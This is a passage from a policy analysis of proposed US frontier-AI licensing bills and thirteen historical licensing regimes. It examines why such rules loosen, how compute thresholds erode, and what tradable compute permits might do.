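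By December the politics had changed, and none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. Advocacy groups ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies had called for those laws to be preserved in a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). They also asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, and for compulsory independent audits.

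Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said that it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". But keeping state powers may lose a bill political support. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though the two are still talking.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

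A compulsory review delays useful models as well as dangerous ones. Maloy responds that companies building the most powerful systems "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. The length of the delay depends mostly on whether testing starts before a model is finished. An evaluator already working inside the company, as under SAFE, could start earlier than a regulator that waits for an application, but would also see more of the company's secrets. NetChoice, a technology industry group, had complained that even the June draft's audits and data sharing put trade secrets at risk.

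Government expertise is a harder problem. The July bill creates the under secretary's office in a single line of its definitions, and the LessWrong essay on that office notes that it would have 180 days to establish all the required rules and mechanisms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned, in discussing a similar proposal from OpenAI, that an approval requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

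The number of applications need not be large. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released four important models a year and a review took 30 days, the regulator would have one or two applications open at a time. Even 90-day reviews would mean about five. The regulator would struggle more to hire people who understand the models as well as the developers do, and to pay them enough to stay. SAFE would need more of these specialists, because laboratories use many versions of a model internally before they release one. Congress could also weaken any of these regimes without repealing it, by cutting the regulator's budget.

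MONITOR and FRONTIER would reduce the need for government testers by using independent verification organisations. But with so few frontier developers, an auditor that lost one client might lose a fifth of its market. The July bill tried to protect auditors' independence with conflict-of-interest rules and directed Congress's audit office to monitor whether there were enough auditors. The institute suggests that, with only about five laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent.

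Compliance costs could also protect large companies from new competitors. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July bill, replied that it would focus on "only the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). PolicyRisk puts the lower size threshold at $50 million. Revenue thresholds spare small firms and, unlike fixed compute thresholds, do not become obsolete when algorithms improve. But a laboratory funded by investors could train a frontier model before it had any revenue, and so avoid the duties meant for the largest firms.

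The choice between an emergency power and a licence matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An emergency order cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded, so the government's last chance to act is before release. MONITOR and SAFE both provide for a check before release, while the July FRONTIER bill relied mainly on audits and emergency orders. None of the three bills could stop a foreign developer from publishing a model abroad.

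*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the text of the July bill, excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk if something similar is publicly available, but only from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). Developers can argue that withholding an answer is pointless when people can get it elsewhere, and open models make that argument easier. Under the bill, a developer could cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. Without that limit, each risky release could excuse the next one, a circularity that also affected the computer controls of the 1990s. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including its lawful use of models.

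### Prospects after the midterms

None of these bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER bill after the day in July when it was introduced and referred to committees. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and MONITOR is only a month old. Their sponsors will have to introduce or reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control after winning in November.

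A Democratic majority makes hearings and committee votes easier to get, but Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate on a bill. President Trump could also veto the bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact it. Trump has preferred voluntary agreements, and Bullock notes that the Trump administration earlier dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws. A licence that leaves those laws in place therefore gives him little he has asked for. Sponsors could try to win his support by restoring the override of state laws, but they might lose the groups that signed the September letter.

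Bipartisan interest has not yet produced a law. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. Five days later, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Opponents have also blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. In early December, only SAFE among the three leading bills had sponsors from both parties, and Maloy was its only Republican sponsor.

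Public opinion and the industry's statements may help the bills. A poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Sam Altman called for standards again in December, after less supportive testimony in 2025. But companies risk little by endorsing standards in general. Their position on MONITOR will be clearer if a committee schedules a vote on requiring approval for their next model.

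Even if SAFE became law, most of its provisions would begin only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those provisions would start in September 2028, two months before a presidential election. The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halt orders, and would hold it for more than a year before the main safety standards applied.

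## What the cases share and where they differ

The table scores thirteen regimes on the three criteria for durability and shows how each gave way. It leaves out the bills in Congress because none has become law.

| Regime | Law in force? | Activity covered? | Can officials still refuse? | How it gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York taxi medallions | Yes | Street hails only | Yes | Bypassing, by app cars |
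| Dublin taxi licences | Yes, but the limit on numbers ended in 2000 | Yes | Not to hold numbers down, until limits returned after 2008 | Loosening, after a court ruling |
| US spectrum licences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loosening of rules on ownership and use |
| Indian mobile licences | Yes | Yes | Yes, but at great cost against the largest debtor | Loosening of payment terms |
| US occupational licences | Yes, with few repeals | Mostly | Yes, usually through practitioners | Waiving, in the pandemic |
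| Computer export licences | Yes | Fewer and fewer machines | Yes, for those machines | Loosening |
| Encryption export licences | Yes | Mainly specialised products | Seldom for ordinary products | Loosening |
| Satellite export licences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Waiving before 1998, loosening from 2013 |
| US reactor licences | Yes | Mostly; other departments approve some reactors | Yes, though a president can dismiss commissioners | Loosening, still under way |
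| US offshore well permits | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with weak oversight before 2010 | Loosening in practice |
| US licences for AI chips to China | Yes | Yes, and some rented computing since November 2026 | Yes, but officials approved large orders for listed military companies | Selling and loosening |
| US licence for two Claude models | No, ended after 18 days | Not any more | Never tested | Waiving, then withdrawal |
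| Chinese registration of AI services | Yes | Public services only | Probably; officials publish no refusals | Loosening, before it began |

These scores are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way, but the first column is much stronger than the next two. Twelve of the thirteen regimes still require the licence, and most of the damage was to what it covered or how freely officials could refuse it. *Executive action that lasts*, a journal article on the durability of presidential decisions, cites earlier research that similarly found that fights over implementation can divert a law from its purpose without its repeal.

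Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, described on a Niskanen Center podcast how the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, survived ten years of attacks but lost two measures that economists who helped design it had counted on to control costs. Congress repealed both the tax on expensive health plans and the independent payment board. An AI licensing law could likewise keep its office, forms and fees but lose the power to refuse anyone a license.

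### A simple model of loosening

Officials who could relax a licence will do so, on a simple view, when

R + B > dH + C

In a simple model, the people who can override a licensing rule loosen it when R + B > dH + C. R is the revenue they gain, B is the political benefit, H is the expected harm, d is the share of that harm they take into account, and C is what they lose by overriding the rule. Suppose R = 4, B = 6, H = 50, d = 0.1 and C = 2. The left side is 10 and the right side is 7, so they loosen the rule. If the revenue goes to someone else, R is 0, the left side falls to 6, and they keep the rule. With R still at 4, raising d to 0.16 or C to 5 would also stop them, because the two sides would be equal.

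Revenue changes the decision in this example only because the other terms are close. If B were 9, officials would loosen even without the money. That is probably closer to what happened with the H200 chip, where the payments were tiny for a national government and the president also wanted a trade deal and a success to announce.

The inequality treats R and B as separate, but a payment can make a concession look like a good bargain and so raise B. Nobody knows H for a frontier model, and lobbyists try to influence officials' estimates of it. B also mixes campaign support with real public benefits, such as cleaner electricity from a new reactor, so the inequality predicts when officials will loosen a rule but does not show whether they should. It has no term for bypassing, which requires no decision by officials. It also leaves out expectations, so it does not capture Kydland and Prescott's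 point that people act differently once they foresee the loosening.

It also describes a single decision, while a licence faces the same test every year. Patashnik cites research which found that a federal programme had a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each year of its first decade. At those rates, about 60% to 66% of programmes would reach their tenth year intact. Those that do are much less likely to end or change substantially afterwards. The research covers government programmes in general, and a licence that costs a few powerful firms money might be less durable.

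### Keeping money and promotion out of the decision

Removing revenue from licensing decisions takes away only one of the reasons to loosen the rules. Under American law, spectrum auction proceeds go to the Treasury and the FCC may not choose a band's use based on the revenue it would bring. The limits on interference have held. But export licences for computers brought in no money, and presidents still raised the thresholds above which computers needed a licence seven times in nine years. Revenue sometimes even protects a licensing requirement, as it seems to have done for Indiana's barbers.

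Selling permits at the highest price creates a separate problem, which Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* found in the sale of state telephone and electricity companies. A government can charge more for a protected monopoly, but competition and widespread local ownership give more people a reason to support the arrangement afterwards. Jamaica gave its telephone company a very high assured return and a very long monopoly, and Spiller warned that this might tempt a later government to renegotiate. Permits for frontier training runs would carry the same risk if a treasury raised their price by promising few competitors.

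Separating regulation from industry promotion also has a mixed record. The offshore agency that combined the two roles long delayed action on safety management, which supports separation. But the NRC, which does not promote the industry, was still lenient at Davis-Besse.

Many governments have nevertheless relied on independent regulators. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, traces how these regulators spread across Europe, from a few in the early 1980s to most countries and sectors by the end of the century. Governments created them partly to make their promises to investors believable, and partly to protect their policies from whoever won the next election. The spread shows that governments expected independence to help, but it doesn't prove that it did. Spiller cautions that an independent agency with a vague mandate may ruin a company even when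 the government does not want it to, so its discretion needs limits too.

For AI, the government has combined another pair of jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments, because they don't depend on developers for money. But the centres depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which is also a large potential customer for the models.

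### Published limits on exemptions

After Congress removed the president's discretion over satellites in 1998, launches of American-built communications satellites on Chinese rockets soon stopped. This is the strongest evidence among the cases for limiting exemptions by statute. The computer rules suggest that publication alone is not enough, since auditors found three of the presidents' reports to Congress inadequate and the thresholds rose anyway.

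Publication can still increase political opposition to an exemption. Chip licence files released in November 2026 showed that officials had approved orders for Tencent and Alibaba, and within three weeks the chairmen of two House committees were demanding a law, though the approvals had already been granted. The rules for early access to AI models are less transparent. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has published no criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" under the June order, so nobody can tell whether a company on the list deserved its place. The Federation wants the national standards institute to publish criteria based on what each partner does.

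### Who can block a change

C is higher when several bodies can block a change, and the cases allow some fairly close comparisons on this point. Only Congress could undo the satellite rule or the NRC's separation from the Energy Department, and both outlasted the offshore split and each of the computer thresholds, which the executive branch could change by itself.

Levy and Spiller's *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It found that many procedures could work if something restrained arbitrary action by officials. Without such restraint, companies would not make long-term investments. *The Institutions of Regulation* concludes from this that the detailed rules on prices and entry matter mainly once those restraints are in place. For AI, this suggests settling who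 may set aside a failed safety test before arguing about the pass mark.

Britain complicates the theory. In *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) report that investment jumped even though Britain had no constitutional protection against government discretion and little experience of regulating private utilities. The licences may be one reason. Spiller lists Britain among the countries that wrote regulatory rules into detailed licences, which in principle neither ministers nor legislators could change on their own.

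That remedy does not transfer easily to frontier AI, because telephone regulation had the opposite problem. A telephone company cannot move its network, so a government is tempted to impose harsher terms once the company has built it. A government that licenses frontier AI is more likely to be too generous. A licence with the force of a contract would reassure the developer but make it harder for the regulator to add conditions when someone discovers a new danger. An AI licence therefore needs to set firm limits on the regulator's power to grant approvals and waivers, while leaving it more freedom to suspend the licence.

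Blocking powers also protect whatever happens by default, which may not be continued licensing. For example, a single veto ended licensing for Colorado's private investigators. Courts can still strike down a limit that several bodies must agree to change, as they did with the protection for NRC commissioners.

### Licence holders and other defenders

Patashnik argues that a policy lasts longer when it creates groups with a stake in it, when people make investments that would be hard to reverse, and when it divides or weakens its opponents. Mobile operators and dentists fit this well, but taxi owners are the counterexample. They had invested up to $1 million each and fought hard, but in New York they lost customers even though their defence preserved the medallion law.

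Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* examines six reforms that served the general public without support from powerful groups. According to Kelman's (2008) review, *How to sustain reforms*, they lasted best when they changed institutions or the way governments make policy. A frontier licence would be a reform of this kind. It would spread a benefit thinly across the public and put large costs on a few companies, a combination that Patashnik treats as a warning sign.

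A licensing law could create some defenders. Auditors would earn money from it, and developers that had paid for strong safeguards would not want rivals to skip them. There is also some support for restraint inside the laboratories. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in the summer of 2026 asking the government to back international work on tools for pacing AI development. But auditors and incumbents would gain from a licence that approved every model after a long and expensive audit, so neither group has much reason to defend refusals.

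### Controlling substitutes

A spectrum licence is hard to bypass because transmitting on somebody else's frequency causes interference, which the victim reports. New York's taxi medallion had no such protection against cars that passengers booked by app. The difference suggests that a licence must cover close substitutes, though a law can last without doing so. The American export licence for satellites remained strict for years after European manufacturers began selling satellites free of American parts, even though by then it was holding back American companies more than Chinese buyers.

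Control of substitutes seems to affect whether a law achieves anything more than whether it survives. The November 2026 rule on rented computing was an attempt to control one substitute for buying AI chips, four years after the chip controls began. It is too recent to count as a success.

### What is different about AI

A regulator of frontier models would have about five main licensees, whereas a dental regulator has thousands. It could know each one well, but each decision would also be a negotiation with a company that the government could hardly ignore. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting dangerous AI development. Barnett expects the companies' political power to grow and notes that they may use their own systems to influence public opinion, but treats this influence as reversible. Society's dependence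 on AI would be harder to undo, because restraint would hurt businesses, armies and ordinary users.

The government is one of those users. An official who might refuse to license an AI model works for a state that wants it for defence, intelligence and its own offices. By contrast, a city that regulated taxis did not need them to run its police force. In the model used here, the government's role as a customer raises B, even if no money changes hands.

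Foreign competition was also the main argument against computer export licences. But Lifland and colleagues argue that if the United States slowed its own developers, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy from and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible while Chinese laboratories are behind and learning from American ones, but it would stop being true if the Chinese laboratories caught up. Barnett thinks lasting restraint would need international verification.

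The speed of change matters partly because some mistakes are permanent. The FCC's authority to auction spectrum lapsed for almost 28 months and then resumed, with little lasting damage. A lapse in a model licence could be much worse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a few chips can run the finished model. If a developer published a dangerous model during a two-week gap, restoring the licence would not undo the release, which Barnett classes as almost impossible to reverse.

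### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Several laws already use training compute to decide which developers have special duties. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. None of these laws creates a licence, but a licence based on compute would probably use the same measure. It would then have the same weakness, because better algorithms and data let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year.

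Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found a median of about 10 times a year, with results from 2 to 400 times, but called the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) also estimates about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest of the main estimates, about 60 times a year, is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

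If a capability takes C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

| Estimate | Yearly fall, g | Time for a requirement of 10²⁶ to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2 | 40 months |
| The 231 language models | 2.7 | 28 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 12 months |
| MIRI's catch-up estimate | 60 | 7 months |

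The range is so wide because developers often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and most estimates don't fully count gains from the later stages of training. It is also unclear what the estimates measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to adopting the transformer and better balancing model size and data, both of which help more as training runs get bigger. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

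If much of the progress depends on scale, a developer confined to small runs would gain less than the headline rates suggest, and a licensing threshold would constrain it for longer. Better data has the opposite effect. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. A developer below the threshold could use the same method to copy a licensed model, which would make access to frontier models part of the problem.

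Developers can also get around compute thresholds by using more compute when a model runs or by fine-tuning an existing model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses when it runs. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model can think for longer or try many answers. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

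The computer thresholds of the 1990s had to be above the speed that officials could no longer control, which kept rising, and below the speed that a weapons designer needed. With AI, the upper limit is the computation a dangerous model needs, and it falls over time. Suppose unmonitored groups can manage 10²³ operations and a dangerous model needs 10²⁶, a 1,000-fold gap. If cheaper chips double what those groups can do each year while the requirement falls tenfold, the gap shrinks twentyfold a year and closes in about two years and four months. If the requirement falls only threefold a year, the gap closes in just under four years.

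It is also unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall. It has to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to catch a particular dangerous capability, but rise if it is meant to catch only the frontier. Political pressure so far has mostly been to raise it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, and that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare their own companies. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

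In the United States, David Sacks objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs, arguing that it was about 100 times below the compute used for leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and many considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, though a reply pointed out that the largest models may still have used more. Even so, a licence requirement starting at 10²⁶ FLOPs would have missed several models at or near the frontier when they came out.

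*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss tracks capability more closely than compute does because it improves when algorithms improve. But it does not capture the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems, and a regulator would need access to the developer's own measurements.

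No case in the table had a threshold that updated by a fixed formula for long enough to test this approach. The closest is the cap on H200 shipments to China, which adjusts without lobbying but is tied to American sales rather than to danger. A formula can remove the yearly argument about a threshold only if it tracks the danger, and nobody has a reliable measure of the danger from AI.

### Tradable compute permits

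Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes replacing case-by-case permission with a market. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and require developers to hold tradable permits. An independent evaluation would set a multiplier on each developer's permit costs. Suppose a permit for 10²⁵ operations costs $50 million. Permits for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $400 million with a multiplier of 0.8 for strong safeguards and $750 million with a multiplier of 1.5 for weak ones, so stronger safeguards could save the developer $350 million.

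Christoph's precedent, the European Union's carbon market, differs from most of these cases because it started weak and became stricter. After it began in 2005, governments handed out too many permits and the price crashed, but regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%.

The "Plan A" scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further. As *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes it, countries would cap the total production of AI chips and robots, sell tradable permits to the highest bidders, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to the paper, this is equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. The charge would be hard to evade because companies would pay before building anything, but ownership would stay concentrated. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein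 and Bedi, 2026) instead proposes applying a market to the running of models, to reward efficiency and help smaller developers and the environment.

A dividend would give millions of voters a visible benefit, which Patashnik's research suggests would help the law survive. But it might not help the cap, because people who receive a share of the revenue have a reason to want more, and selling extra permits may be the easiest way to provide it.

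Rapid progress in algorithms is a bigger difficulty. Europe's 47% reduction works out at about 3% a year. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls tenfold a year, a regulator might have to cut the cap by 90% a year to hold the risk steady. Owners of long-lasting permits would fight this, as medallion owners would have, and would have a better claim for compensation if the government had sold them the permits. Permits that expired after a year would largely avoid this problem, but they would make long projects riskier.

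Carbon markets also work because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but Christoph accepts that "Compute is not harm". A cap on total compute can still allow a dangerous run, and trading would send permits to the developer willing to pay most. The risk multiplier is meant to correct for this, but it would make the evaluator's judgement worth hundreds of millions of dollars to each applicant. Christoph also worries that developers would split up their runs to stay below the threshold. Tradable permits could ration compute reasonably well, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular model is safe, and developers should not be able to buy that decision.

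### The case against durability

A rule can last because people have stopped paying attention to it. *How long do policy changes matter* summarises a study of more than 800 American state policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The effect was similar for important and unimportant policies. The explanation that best fits the data is that interest fades after the vote. Many policies are therefore in place or absent for reasons unrelated to what voters now want.

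An AI licence might not get the same protection. Policies were less likely to last if they affected more people directly or had more news coverage before the vote, and AI affects many people and gets a lot of coverage. The study also counts a policy as surviving if some version of it is still in place, which is little evidence of whether officials enforce it. But the study does weaken any argument that a policy must be good because it has lasted. Hawaii's licences for barbers, for example, survived at least three official recommendations to end them.

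The same terms that protect a good rule in the model also protect a bad one. Suppose a licence has become nearly pointless, so that H is only 5, while R + B is still 10 and d is 0.1. Officials drop it if C is 2 but keep it if C is 12, as Congress kept the satellite rule after officials had come to think it harmful. Levy and Spiller accept this drawback, concluding that commitment may require inflexible regulation. Spiller mentions that a tightly bound regulator may be unable to deal with new products and technologies, which AI produces every few months.

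Barnett would answer that the risks are unequal, because a government can relax a strict rule later but cannot recall a dangerous model, and there may be no clear warning before the point of no return. Governments rarely repeal anything, though, which weakens the first point, and a needlessly strict licence could delay medicines and other useful work for decades. The danger of an irreversible mistake is still a strong reason to make the power to refuse a licence durable, along with the procedure for using it, while leaving the tests and thresholds open to regular revision. Those revisions would attract lobbying, as the computer thresholds did, so the regulator would have to publish its evidence for each one.

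### How much thirteen cases can show

Thirteen regimes are too few to separate the effects of seven features, particularly when the features tend to occur together. The satellite rule was backed by a statute and followed a scandal about Chinese missiles, and either could explain why it lasted. Ten of the thirteen are American, and the Commerce Department ran several of them, so they are not independent tests. The AI cases also have short histories. The licence for the two Claude models lasted less than three weeks, and the chip payments have not yet been through a year of large sales.

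There is also no good measure of what most of these regimes prevented. Nobody knows how many reactor accidents the NRC stopped, or how far export licences slowed a foreign weapons laboratory. Comparisons within a single field are more reliable than the overall tally, because fewer other things change. The satellite rules before and after 1998 are one example. The offshore agency before and after each reorganisation will be another, though any effect of the latest merger on safety may take years to appear.
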